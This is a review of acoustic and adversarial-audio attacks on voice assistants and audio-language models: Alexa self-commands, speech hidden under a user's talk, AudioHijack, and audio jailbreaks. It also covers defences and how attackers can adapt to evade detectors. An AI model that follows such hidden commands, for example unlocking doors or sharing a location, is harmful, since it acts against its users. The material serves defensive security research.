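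They describe two ways to get such audio onto the device. In the first, the user opens a skill (a third-party application for Amazon's assistant Alexa) that tunes the Echo to the attacker's radio station. The attacker can change the broadcast at any time and reach many speakers at once, but must first trick people into opening the skill. Amazon checks skills before publishing them, but the code runs on the developer's server, so the developer can change it afterwards. Only developers in the United States could make radio skills.

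The second way is Bluetooth. A visitor who is briefly alone with the speaker can pair a phone with it, which took 25 seconds on average and needed no PIN. The phone can reconnect days later. Esposito and colleagues measured their success rates over Bluetooth because it works in any country, so those rates are weak evidence about the radio route, the route that could reach many homes.

Their commands were ordinary synthetic speech that anyone could understand. They also extensively tested tools that compute adversarial audio for playback through the air. A few of those sounds worked, but too rarely for an attacker to rely on them. Their takeover of a real home speaker therefore depended on a design fault in the product and hardly at all on adversarial perturbations.

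The main tests used a third-generation Echo Dot at medium volume. Esposito and colleagues recorded seven commands in ten synthetic voices and played each of the 70 recordings about 12 times in each of three positions. In the best voice, asking for the time worked in more than 90% of attempts in every position, while dialling a phone number never worked. The Echo lowers its volume as soon as it recognises the wake phrase, which made the rest of a long command too quiet. A software flaw let the attackers keep the volume up, and dialling then worked in more than 90% of attempts when the Echo stood among other objects, which reflected the sound back to its microphones. These reflections made the plain speech louder, though they usually make a computed perturbation less effective.

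Using the same flaw, Esposito and colleagues turned off the lights in one researcher's house in 93% of attempts, called a chosen number in 73% and changed a linked calendar in 88%. They bought items on Amazon every time, but this seems to be based on only five attempts, since they report one misheard product as 20%. The paper's headline figure of 99% is higher than three of these four rates. They name smart door locks as a possible target, but lights were the only household appliance they tested.

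The researchers then visited three households and put their own Echo where each family kept its speaker. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did everyone in the next room when the door was open. With the door closed, two thirds still heard them, and nobody in a room farther away did. The attack therefore suits an empty room or house. In all three homes, the researchers could also reconnect from outside and issue commands from 3 to 8 metres away, through one or two walls. Closed windows gave no protection because the Bluetooth signal passed through the wall and the sound came from inside the home.

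The families' reactions suggest that users may not recognise odd behaviour as a sign of an attack. Participants talked to a malicious skill that imitated Alexa, and it captured all 41 of their commands. They all noticed slow or wrong answers but attributed them to a bug, and one restarted the device. However, they knew they were taking part in usability tests on the researchers' speaker, which may have made them more tolerant of faults.

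Amazon rated the vulnerabilities as medium severity when Esposito and colleagues reported them. The results apply to the Echo software of the time. Because much of Alexa runs on Amazon's servers, the company can change how existing speakers behave, so the 2022 success rates don't show how an Echo would respond today.

### Speaking over the user

An attacker can also wait until the user has woken the assistant. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu and colleagues study an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking, so that the user's voice helps cover it. The attacker has black-box access, does not control what the user says, and can only make sounds near the device.

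Liu and colleagues disguised commands in ten ways, including ultrasound, whispering, fast speech, dialect and a foreign language. They mixed the commands into speech and gave the recordings to 11 models that could use more than 50 simulated tools. On average, the models followed 72% of the foreign-language commands and 6% of the whispered ones. They followed simulated DolphinAttack commands most often, at 82%. But the models received sound files, with no microphone to turn ultrasound back into speech, so this figure depends on how well the recordings imitate that step.

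These attacks often disrupt the user's own request. The models carried out 76% of the requests without interference but only 25% with it. Someone who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has a reason to look at the screen, so they may notice an attack even if they cannot hear it.

More capable models were not safer. Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of the attackers' commands, whereas the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 27%. But Flash-Lite also carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody was attacking it, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its apparent resistance may partly be a general failure to follow instructions. Upgrading an assistant to a more capable model could therefore also make it more likely to follow attackers' commands.

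The only consumer device named in the study is the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other applications. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory, aged 20 to 40, asked it about the weather and a travel route while the researchers played hidden commands, indoors and outdoors. Each volunteer completed ten trials for each of three groups of attacks. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed the distorted commands. When the command was in a dialect or a foreign language, some heard a voice but did not understand the command.

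In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location through a map application and texted the link to the attacker. The paper's text describes a noisy office but its illustration shows a quiet one, so the noise level is unclear. The inaudible commands required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which would arouse suspicion in someone else's home, whereas a foreign-language command needs only an ordinary loudspeaker.

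At half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. At 2 to 5 metres, a foreign-language command worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance, but Liu and colleagues report each combination only as a success or a failure. They say smart speakers, AI glasses and other phones still need testing.

### What the assistant is allowed to do

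Even when an assistant recognizes an attacker's command correctly, the command does no harm unless the assistant has a function to carry it out. The Echo that Esposito and colleagues tested in 2022 could control appliances, make calls, buy goods and edit a calendar, and in some countries it could answer or delete email. Its abilities in a particular home depended on what the owner had connected, so a command could open the front door only if the lock was linked to the assistant.

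Some sensitive actions on the Echo required a spoken PIN. This stops a stranger who doesn't know the PIN, but the skill that imitated Alexa could have asked the user for it. The Echo sometimes checked a request by repeating the name of the appliance, which is weak protection because the attacker's recording could answer yes.

Other safeguards work only if the user notices them. Amazon sends an email after a purchase, so the owner can cancel the order. During a phone call the Echo shows a green light, but only 27% of the 18 Echo owners in the researchers' survey knew what the light meant. The owner has much less time to stop an attacker from opening a lock or sending a message than to cancel a purchase.

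Language-model assistants give an attacker more targets because they can combine functions. The assistant on the Doubao phone gave away its user's location by combining a map application and a text message in response to one command. The maker's list of permitted functions understates the risk on such a device, since two functions that are harmless on their own can do damage in sequence.

Ling and colleagues say speech-driven language models are already widespread on phones, in smart-home assistants and in vehicles, citing Amazon's Alexa, Apple's voice features in iOS and Google's Gemini Nano on Android. How much an attacker gains from any of them depends mainly on whether the assistant can act while the screen is locked and which actions need a second step on the screen. These details vary with the product, the country and the owner's settings.

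### In a car

Evidence from vehicles is much more limited. In 2017, DolphinAttack used ultrasonic speech to manipulate a car's navigation system. That trial came before language-model assistants and did not involve the steering or the brakes.

The later attacks on audio-language models were not tested in cars. Liu and colleagues suggest distorted commands for noisy settings such as streets and car interiors, but their physical experiments don't include a vehicle. Ling and colleagues mention driving as a common use of speech-driven models but did not test in a car either. How well these attacks would work in a car must therefore be inferred largely from the acoustics.

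The short distances inside a car favour the attacker, because the perturbations in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* lost much of their effect within a few metres. A phone in a cup holder or a loudspeaker in the door is likely to be within a metre or two of the car's microphone, and the upholstery absorbs some of the echoes. A computed perturbation might well keep more of its effect in a parked car than in a living room.

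In a moving car, road noise interferes with the perturbation. Suppose the cabin noise measures 65 decibels and a podcast plays at 70. A perturbation 29 decibels below the podcast, about the level of AudioHijack's quietest speech results, would measure 41 decibels. That is 24 decibels below the road noise, or about a sixteenth of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner's early perturbations failed with much less interference. An attacker could make the perturbation louder, and the road noise would also help hide it from the driver.

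For someone in the next vehicle, a closed window is a serious obstacle, particularly to ultrasound. Suppose the glass weakens every frequency by 30 decibels. A command spoken outside then arrives 30 decibels weaker, but squaring in the microphone doubles the loss for a command sent by ultrasound:

2 × 30 = 60 decibels, or 1/1,000 of the amplitude through an open window

Glass usually blocks high frequencies more than low ones, so the real loss could be greater. SurfingAttack sent ultrasound through glass tabletops, but its transmitter and the victim's phone both touched the table, whereas a car's microphone does not normally touch the window.

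A car with several microphones can use differences in when a voice reaches each one to help work out who is speaking. If the driver's mouth is 0.5 metres from one microphone and 1.2 metres from another, the voice reaches the second about 2 milliseconds later, which is 33 samples at 16,000 samples per second. A passenger's voice produces a different delay. Software that accepts certain commands only from the driver's seat could use the delay to reject a phone on the back seat or a loudspeaker on the pavement. If the software accepts commands from any occupant, the delay won't distinguish the phone from the passenger holding it.

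A car's own loudspeakers can play a hostile podcast or radio programme close to the microphone. However, the car has an exact copy of what it is playing, so it can estimate how that audio will sound at the microphone and subtract the estimate from the signal. Smart speakers can do the same. *Alexa versus Alexa* showed that this does not always work, since the Echo Dot still recognised commands in its own output.

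A driver has little attention to spare for a screen and may miss a message that the assistant sends in the background. A changed destination or an unexpected voice is easier to notice, but noticing it distracts the driver. None of these experiments measured what drivers notice or how they react. The household results are a poor substitute because those participants had no task more urgent than listening to the speaker.

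A parked car may be the most worrying case, because there is no road noise and no driver to intervene. If its assistant can unlock the doors and responds while the owner is away, a sound could help a thief. This is a supposition, but DolphinAttack's trial supports the narrower claim that hidden speech can reach a car's voice controls and interfere with navigation.

### How a test on models became a threat to smart speakers

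Chen and colleagues presented AudioHijack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, and the press recast it as a threat to people at home. Futurism, a technology news site, asked readers to imagine a background video that hijacks "your smart speaker or phone's AI assistant" and gives access to their photos and bank accounts. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, wrote that the attack only required playing ordinary media near a device. Infobae's *Asistentes de voz y chatbots pueden ser manipulados con sonidos invisibles* (2026) said that sounds hidden in podcasts and video calls could control voice assistants.

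Chen and colleagues didn't test their attacks in a home or a car. They gave sound files to 13 open models and sent others over the internet to three commercial voice agents, so they didn't play the sounds through a loudspeaker in a room or have to wake a device. They state that they examined no integrated platforms or devices, and they leave tests on phones and smart speakers to future work.

The chance of success in a living room is a product of several probabilities:

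P(assistant is listening) × P(sound survives the room) × P(model obeys) × P(application carries out the action)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. AudioHijack's rates of 79% to 96% are mainly estimates of the third. If that one were 90% and the other three were 50% each, the attack would work about 11% of the time. The 50% figures are arbitrary, because nobody has measured the other steps for this attack. An 11% risk would still be alarming for a recording that reaches a large audience, but it is far lower than the headlines suggest.

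Infobae also reported that attacks developed on open models carry over easily to commercial products, which is roughly true of products built on the same model. The sounds worked much less often on the agent with a different language model.

In a statement to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reproduced by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that they had tested the model "through controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Microsoft added that in practice developers build models into applications, and that it gives them tools and guidance for adding further layers of protection. Mistral AI, whose agents the researchers had also attacked, did not reply to the magazine. Chen and colleagues had reported the vulnerabilities to both companies.

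Futurism thought the statement should make people hesitate before connecting personal information to Microsoft's voice models, and Inc. Russia observed that the company had named no specific fix. Microsoft's description of the test is accurate. When a model writes a request to send an email, the surrounding application still has to send it, which matters because the application can refuse or ask the user. But Microsoft does not dispute in the statement that the model wrote such requests, and it leaves every developer who builds on the model to protect users.

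### Demonstrations and incidents

The confusion has spread to the AI incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in the database, lists smart speakers among the targets. It classifies the AudioHijack study as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that harm is "realized or highly plausible". The text is labelled as AI-generated, and the page warns that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

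Chen and colleagues' experiment had no victim, so it was not an incident in the ordinary sense. They ran the open models themselves, used the commercial ones through their official interfaces and put placeholder addresses in the malicious links and emails. Anyone who counts database entries to estimate how often criminals use such attacks would mistakenly include this experiment. The press reports on AudioHijack do not name a victim either, and the people whose devices misbehaved in *Alexa versus Alexa* and *Piggybacking on Perception* were all taking part in a study.

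This is only weak evidence that nobody has used hidden sounds against a real household. Ling and colleagues point out that spoken exchanges are brief and usually leave no record the user can check before the assistant acts. The families who talked to the false Alexa blamed a bug, and someone who finds an unexpected order on their account may well suspect a child or the television.

Criminals may also have little use for such sounds so far. According to UTSA's account of NUIT, the most popular way into a device is social engineering, such as luring people into installing a malicious application. A burglar who finds a house empty can give the smart speaker a command in a normal voice.

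## What can defenders do at the microphone, in the model and at the action?

Defenders can intervene at the microphone, in the recorded signal, inside the model, or when the assistant tries to act. A defence at one of these points rarely covers every attack. For example, fixing the microphone flaw that ultrasonic commands exploit would not stop AudioHijack's perturbations, which work in files fed straight to the model. Defences can also cause misheard words or refused requests in ordinary use. A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an attacker who knows about it, because the attacker can account for it when searching for a new perturbation.

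### Keeping ultrasound out

Devices already filter out frequencies above human hearing, but only after distortion has turned ultrasonic commands into speech. To stop these commands, a maker has to block the ultrasound earlier, with a cover that muffles very high frequencies or a microphone that hardly responds to them. DolphinAttack's range varied widely between phones, which suggests that such hardware choices matter.

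Such a filter has little effect on normal use, because speech models that take 16,000 samples a second receive nothing above 8,000 hertz anyway. An attacker who knows about it can respond only by transmitting more power. The recovered voice scales with the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so a cover that weakens the ultrasound by 20 decibels weakens the voice by 40. The near-ultrasonic commands in Sirens' Whisper are harder to block, because part of their signal lies in the range a phone needs to record music.

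A device with several microphones can also check whether a sound reaches them as a voice would. Sound at 1,000 hertz has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres and bends around a smart speaker, so microphones on both sides receive it at similar strength. At 25,000 hertz the wavelength is 1.4 centimetres, and the device blocks some of the sound from reaching the far side. If the ultrasound is 6 decibels weaker there, the command recovered from it is 12 decibels weaker. EarArray, a 2021 defence against DolphinAttack, works this way. An attacker who knows about it might surround the device with transmitters, but that is much harder than hiding one.

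In their paper on SUAD, Liu and colleagues point out that such methods need dedicated hardware. They also object that detectors may flag an attack only after the assistant has carried out the command, and that switching off the microphone interrupts the user. A maker could avoid late detection by holding each command until the check is complete.

### Jamming with the phone's own loudspeaker

SUAD includes a defence that needs no new parts. The phone's loudspeaker continuously plays a quiet computed perturbation δ on a carrier wave of 18,000 hertz. If an attacker transmits a voice v on a carrier of amplitude a and frequency f, squaring in the microphone leaves approximately

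a² × v + a × δ × cos(2π × (f − 18,000) × t)

The first term is the hidden command and the second is interference. With the 21,000 hertz carrier used in SUAD's attack, the interference is around 3,000 hertz, within the speech band. When nobody is attacking, the perturbation has no ultrasonic carrier to mix with, so the device filters out nearly all of it and the user's voice remains intact.

The defender doesn't know when an attack will start or which carrier it will use. Liu and colleagues therefore computed the perturbation over many time shifts and carrier frequencies, aiming to make a speech recogniser get more than 70% of the characters wrong. On the phones they tested, the perturbation blocked over 98% of attempts to wake the assistant by SurfingAttack, DolphinAttack and SUAD's own attack, from 50 centimetres away. Ordinary spoken wake phrases worked as well as before.

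Liu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the jamming. Such an attacker could use more power, since in the expression above doubling a makes the command four times as strong but the interference only twice as strong. A carrier far from 18,000 hertz should also push the interference out of the speech band, although they found slightly better protection at the higher carriers they tried. They also tested only spoken wake phrases, not a computed perturbation like VRIFLE's that arrives after the user has woken the assistant.

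Liu and colleagues call the constant tone inaudible, but it may bother children, who can hear 18,000 hertz.

### What a device maker can do and a file service cannot

SUAD works because the defender controls a loudspeaker a few centimetres from the microphone. A device maker with that kind of control can also compare the signals from several microphones, subtract the device's own playback, and check whether the owner's phone is nearby or a car is moving.

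A service that receives recordings has none of these options. It typically gets a single channel of 16,000 samples a second, which contains the recovered command but not the ultrasonic carrier. The command resembles ordinary speech, and the service can't tell whether someone spoke in the room, a hidden transmitter produced the words or an attacker edited the file. Even software on a phone that records 48,000 samples a second captures nothing above 24,000 hertz, so it can't detect DolphinAttack's higher carriers directly.

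The service can replace its model for all its customers at once, but hardware is much harder to change. No update can put a filter in front of a microphone or add a second microphone to a speaker already sold, and a recall would be expensive for a threat with no confirmed victims. Makers can protect devices already in use only through software, and only if those devices still receive updates. They can add checks on the signal, a safer model, tighter rules about what a voice command may do and, if the loudspeaker can reproduce 18,000 hertz, jamming.

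### Asking the user to repeat the request

Another defence is to ask the user to repeat a request when the recording looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues, who studied interference below 20 hertz, propose a method for this called the Distributional Requery Guard. It adds up the energy at each frequency over the whole recording and compares the resulting profile with the average for clean recordings and the average for recordings with interference. If the profile is closer to the average with interference, the assistant asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings, with an instruction to rely only on what is intelligible and consistent in the two.

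Across six models, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. It rose by less when the interference continued, so an attacker who knows of the defence can weaken it by continuing to transmit. A second recording also helped against other kinds of noise and perturbation, giving the best or joint best result in 19 of 24 comparisons. All of these tests used simulated interference.

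Suppressing the low frequencies worked less well, which is surprising because the interference was designed to lie between 5 and 20 hertz. A possible explanation is that 0.06% to 0.08% of its energy leaks above 20 hertz. If the recordings run from −1 to 1 and the speech has an average amplitude of about 0.05, the interference is strong enough for this leak to have roughly as much power as the speech.

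In ordinary use, the main drawback is unnecessary repetition. A detector trained only on audiobook recordings caught all the interference in a collection of acted emotional speech, but 41% of its alarms were false. Training on a mixture of recordings reduced this share to 19%. Processing two clean recordings made little difference in most tests, though Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on general audio questions fell from 75% to 62%.

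The idea suits a live assistant better than a service that processes uploaded files. A perturbed video is usually playing different audio by the time someone repeats a question, but uploading the same file again repeats the perturbation.

### Removing or disturbing the perturbation

Some perturbations are inaudible because they lie below the masking threshold. A defender can delete everything below that threshold before the model receives the recording, which removes nothing that people could have heard. Dompteur, an earlier defence for speech recognisers, does this and trains the recogniser on what remains. Attacks are still possible, but an attacker who knows about the filter has to put the perturbation above the threshold, where listeners can notice it.

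AudioHijack's echo-like changes, however, are audible, so a filter that removes only inaudible sound leaves them in place. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison of hiding methods because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden that way. A defender could also try to remove echo, but an attacker could include echo removal in the search for a perturbation.

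Adding random noise or running a denoising program can also disrupt a perturbation. *SmoothGuard* (2025) combines noise with clustering to defend multimodal models. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such treatment worsened Qwen2-Audio's answers to ordinary recordings, using an automatic judge that scored them from 1 to 10.

| Treatment of ordinary recordings | Wrong words, clear speech | Wrong words, harder speech | Answer score |
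|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest setting | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, strongest setting | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| SPIRIT, changing 5% of neurons | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

Denoising raised the share of failed jailbreak attempts from 20.5% to 99.2%, but the attacker had not prepared for it. Gupta and colleagues found that degrading the sound did not reliably weaken their jailbreaks. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen and colleagues tested MP3 and AAC compression, among other defences, and concluded that audio models need better ones. A perturbation that still works after being played through a loudspeaker in a room has already survived harsher distortion than mild compression.

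To detect an attack, WaveGuard transcribes a recording, distorts it slightly and transcribes it again. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text both times, while a fragile perturbation may stop working, which changes the transcript. An audio-language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the AudioHijack team compared the model's next-token probabilities instead of its text.

Chen and colleagues scored the detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for all four kinds of distortion. They suggest that the distortions left the echo-like perturbation largely intact and that the probabilities were too unstable to compare. WaveGuard's original design, which compares transcripts,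 might still work well on speech recognisers.

Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed 21% to 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of clean recordings. A home assistant using it would question at least one ordinary request in five, which is too many for everyday use.

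### Warnings, self-checks and attention

The AudioHijack team also tested defences that rely on the model itself. They put examples of ordinary and attacked recordings in the prompt to warn Voxtral-Mini about hidden instructions. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more only for refusing requests and passing on phishing links. The team had computed the attack sounds for the model without the warning. An attacker who expected the warning could include it in the contexts used to search for the sounds, so even this small benefit might disappear.

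They then asked the model to compare its own reply with the user's instruction. This self-check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies, so someone who made ten requests a day would get a false alarm roughly every two or three days. It did better on overtly malicious replies, but it almost never caught attacks that made the model falsely claim to hear nothing or refuse without good reason, because those replies look like ordinary failures.

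Attention weights gave a much clearer signal. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention away from the user's instruction and towards the recording. For each part of the model that computes attention, Chen and colleagues measured the difference

D = attention to the recording − attention to the user's instruction

A simple classifier, trained on a few numbers reduced from the long list of differences, separated attacked recordings from clean ones. It caught 93% of attacks (a recall of 0.93), and 98% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.98).

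They also tested an attacker who knows about this detector and lowers the floor κ in the attack's attention penalty to 0.01. This made the attack much harder to detect, cutting the detector's precision to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. A more determined attacker could add the detector's output to the loss and search directly for a sound that evades it, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

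Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, the first pair of figures implies that the detector flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. If an assistant processed a million recordings, 100 of them containing attacks, the detector would catch 93 attacks and raise about 19,000 false alarms. Against the adapted attack, it would catch 69 and raise about 77,000 false alarms. The assistant's maker could not reasonably block every flagged request, but could ask for extra confirmation when a flagged recording leads to a sensitive action.

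### Defences made for jailbreaks

Most defences published since early 2025 are designed to stop harmful answers, so their results give little evidence of whether they would stop a hidden instruction to send an ordinary email. In SPIRIT, Djanibekov and colleagues find the neurons whose values change most when a perturbation is present. While the model runs, they replace those values with the ones the unperturbed recording produces, a technique called activation patching. Changing 5% of the neurons in the language model left the quality of ordinary answers intact, and the best versions stopped up to 99% of jailbreaks.

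That 99% is a best case, because the tests used the original clean recording for the patch. A real defender has only the attacked version and would have to denoise it first. Djanibekov and colleagues did use denoised recordings to measure the effect on ordinary requests, so the security and usefulness figures come from different set-ups. SPIRIT also needs three times as much computation as a normal reply. The attacker had full access to the model but computed the perturbations with the defence switched off.

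In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) assume that audio-language models already contain shortcuts to safe behaviour, and look for a universal change to the audio that would trigger these shortcuts. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the frequencies that matter for the models' safety judgements differ from those they need to understand speech. A defender could therefore alter the safety-related frequencies while leaving speech intelligible.

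Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, asked whether jailbroken models fail to recognise a harmful request or recognise it and answer anyway. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using values in the models' middle layers, even when the models went on to comply. AEGIS uses that signal as a gate. A small network estimates a risk g between 0 and 1 from the vector h in one middle layer, and if the risk exceeds a threshold, the model's later layers are adjusted:

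h ← h + α × g × B(A(h))

A and B are small trained matrices that push the model towards refusal, and α sets the strength of the push. Across six models and three collections of jailbreaks, the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. It was 2.6% when the training data left out the collection used for testing. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points. On Qwen2-Audio, they rose by 5.3 points with the gate and 21.9 without it, so limiting the push to risky requests evidently prevents many refusals of harmless ones.

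AEGIS was less effective on Voxtral-Small than on average: the version tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks cut unsafe answers only from 18.9% to 10.3% on one collection and from 22.8% to 13.2% on another. Liao and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at AEGIS itself.

They also retested other defences on Qwen2-Audio. RRS, from *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), retrains the model. *SARSteer* and OmniSteer, the latter from Wang and colleagues' work on omni-models, push the model's internal vectors towards refusal during use. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on each collection and the rise in refusals of harmless requests.

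| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Added refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 16.70 | 42.45 | 0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 9.73 | 26.96 | 33.94 | 12.0 |
| Transcribing the speech first | 12.15 | 31.09 | 3.17 | 1.4 |
| RRS | 11.61 | 26.32 | 38.71 | 11.3 |
| ALMGuard | 13.09 | 22.73 | 43.55 | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.43 | 6.13 | 26.91 | 41.6 |
| OmniSteer | 12.21 | 17.02 | 42.96 | 0.8 |
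| AEGIS | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 5.3 |

ALMGuard did slightly worse than no defence on all three collections. Its original results may still hold, because Liao and colleagues retrained it on their own data and tested one model, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. But the poor result is a reason not to rely on a defence that only its inventors have tested. The weak result for RRS is less surprising, since its developers designed it for plain harmful questions and expected adversarial audio to remain a risk.

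The transcription row shows that transcribing speech first, as a cascaded assistant does, can help or hurt. It nearly eliminated the jailbreaks in SACRED-Bench, which spread a request across a conversation between several speakers, but almost doubled the success of those in JALMBench. A transcript removes tricks that depend on the sound, but those that depend on the wording still reach the model. Transcription also fails when a perturbation makes the transcriber write the attacker's command.

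### Defences for both pictures and sound

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) presents a detector of harmful requests that works on text, pictures and sound. The detector was 95.44% accurate on one group of image tests and 79.76% on another, which used pictures of words encrypted in various ways. It did about as well on spoken requests as on written ones, or better. *Omni-UBench* (2026) compares such guardrails for safety, usefulness and reliability.

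These detectors look for harmful content, which a hidden instruction may not contain. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* tested Llama-Guard-3, a content filter from Meta, on its third-party attack, which aimed to produce a rude refusal. The filter caught none of the disguised versions, probably because a single swear word was the only warning sign. An instruction to unlock a door would contain even less for a filter to detect. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that separate guard models delay the reply and are themselves vulnerable to sophisticated perturbations.

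Kumar and colleagues, who tested attacks on both pictures and speech, propose comparing the model's safety judgements of a recording and its transcript. A difference would suggest that something in the sound other than the words had changed the outcome. They have not tested the idea and warn that it could multiply the computation needed. To catch hidden instructions, a maker would do better to check the action requested in the model's reply to the recording against the transcript. If the transcript is a question about the weather and the reply contains a command to unlock a door, the application should block the command.

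Another approach trains the encoder to resist perturbations. The *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes FARE, which does this for pictures. In general form, the training adjusts the encoder's weights w to

minimise the average of max ‖E_w(x + d) − E₀(x)‖², over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

For each picture x, FARE finds the perturbation that changes the encoder's output most, then adjusts the weights so that the output for the perturbed picture stays close to what the original encoder, E₀, produces for x. The language model doesn't need retraining because it still receives vectors similar to those it was trained on. For sound, the survey lists added noise and a method for voice-guided navigation as defenses, but no equivalent of FARE.

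Defenders could train an audio encoder the same way, and since many products share open encoders, one hardened encoder could protect several of them. But this training only prepares the encoder for the kinds of perturbation it includes. AudioHijack's echoes change many samples by more than a small ε, so the training would have to search over room effects too. It would also have to avoid making the encoder worse at understanding people in real rooms.

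### Limiting the action

Speaker recognition can reject a stranger's voice, but it sometimes also rejects an owner with a cold or a guest who has permission. It protects only modestly against a prepared attacker, since SUAD could clone the owner's voice and Siri checked the speaker only when it woke up. A perturbation may not need to imitate anyone. If the owner wakes the assistant and the sound from a video hijacks the reply, the voice check has already passed. The application would have to verify that the request for this particular action came in the owner's voice.

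Asking for confirmation before an action gives the user a chance to object. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation before sending an email were the main obstacle to AudioHijack's calendar attack. But confirmation was left to the model, which sometimes didn't ask, and a perturbation that controls the reply might also suppress the request. An application rule that requires confirmation is safer because the model cannot skip it.

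Confirmation by voice is weaker than confirmation by hand, because a loudspeaker that can play a command can also play a spoken "yes". If a hijacked model words the question, it may also describe a different action from the one it is about to take. The application should therefore generate the question from the actual request and show it on a screen, with a button for the answer. Frequent questions make confirmation less effective, since people who confirm many harmless actions a day tend to approve the next one without reading it.

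Limiting the assistant's tools avoids some of that burden. An assistant could lose the ability to send messages or control devices while it processes a recording from outside, and regain it when the user makes a new request. This would stop a perturbed voicemail from triggering an email, but a request such as "listen to this message and add the appointment to my calendar" would also need a further step. These limits apply however the instruction arrives. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that prompt injection also works on Google's Gemini through Android notifications, where no microphone defence would help.

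The rules can depend on the consequences and on the situation. Locking a door is nearly harmless, so an assistant can do it for anyone, but unlocking it could require the owner to press a button on their phone. A driver shouldn't have to read a screen in a moving car, but can press a button on the steering wheel to accept a new destination. The car can keep its doors closed at speed, whatever command the assistant sends. When it is parked and empty, it could ignore voice commands unless the key is nearby. An attacker who knows these rules can't get past them with sound alone and must steal the phone or key, deceive the owner, or break into the application.

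### One hidden command at a front door

Suppose a perturbation in a video makes a home assistant send an unlock command to the door while the owner asks about the weather. Without any defence, all 100 out of 100 attempts would succeed. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the model's detection rate.

At the microphone, an ultrasonic filter and SUAD's jamming don't help, because the perturbation lies within the speech band. Using several microphones can help by separating the owner's voice from the television. Suppose this stops 50 of 100 attempts. Denoising might stop 10 more, since the attacker has designed the perturbation to survive most of it. Inspecting the model's attention would then catch 69% of the remaining 40, the rate AudioHijack reports for an attacker who has adapted to the defense. About 12 attempts would get through, and each would open the door if the lock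 obeys voice commands.

If the lock also requires owners to approve the command on their phones, and 5% do so without thinking, fewer than one door opens. With that rule alone, five doors would open, which is fewer than with the other three layers together. If more than about 12% of owners approve without thinking, the other three layers would do better. Multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently, so an attacker who searches for a sound that defeats several at once will open more doors than calculated.

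If the attacker sends the same command as ultrasonic speech, SUAD's jamming stops about 98 of 100 attempts to wake the assistant. The signal and model layers do little to stop the roughly two that get through, because the recovered command is ordinary speech with no perturbation to remove or detect. A stranger shouting the command through the letterbox also gets past these defences, and needs no equipment. In that case, only the speaker check or the rule at the lock can keep the door closed.
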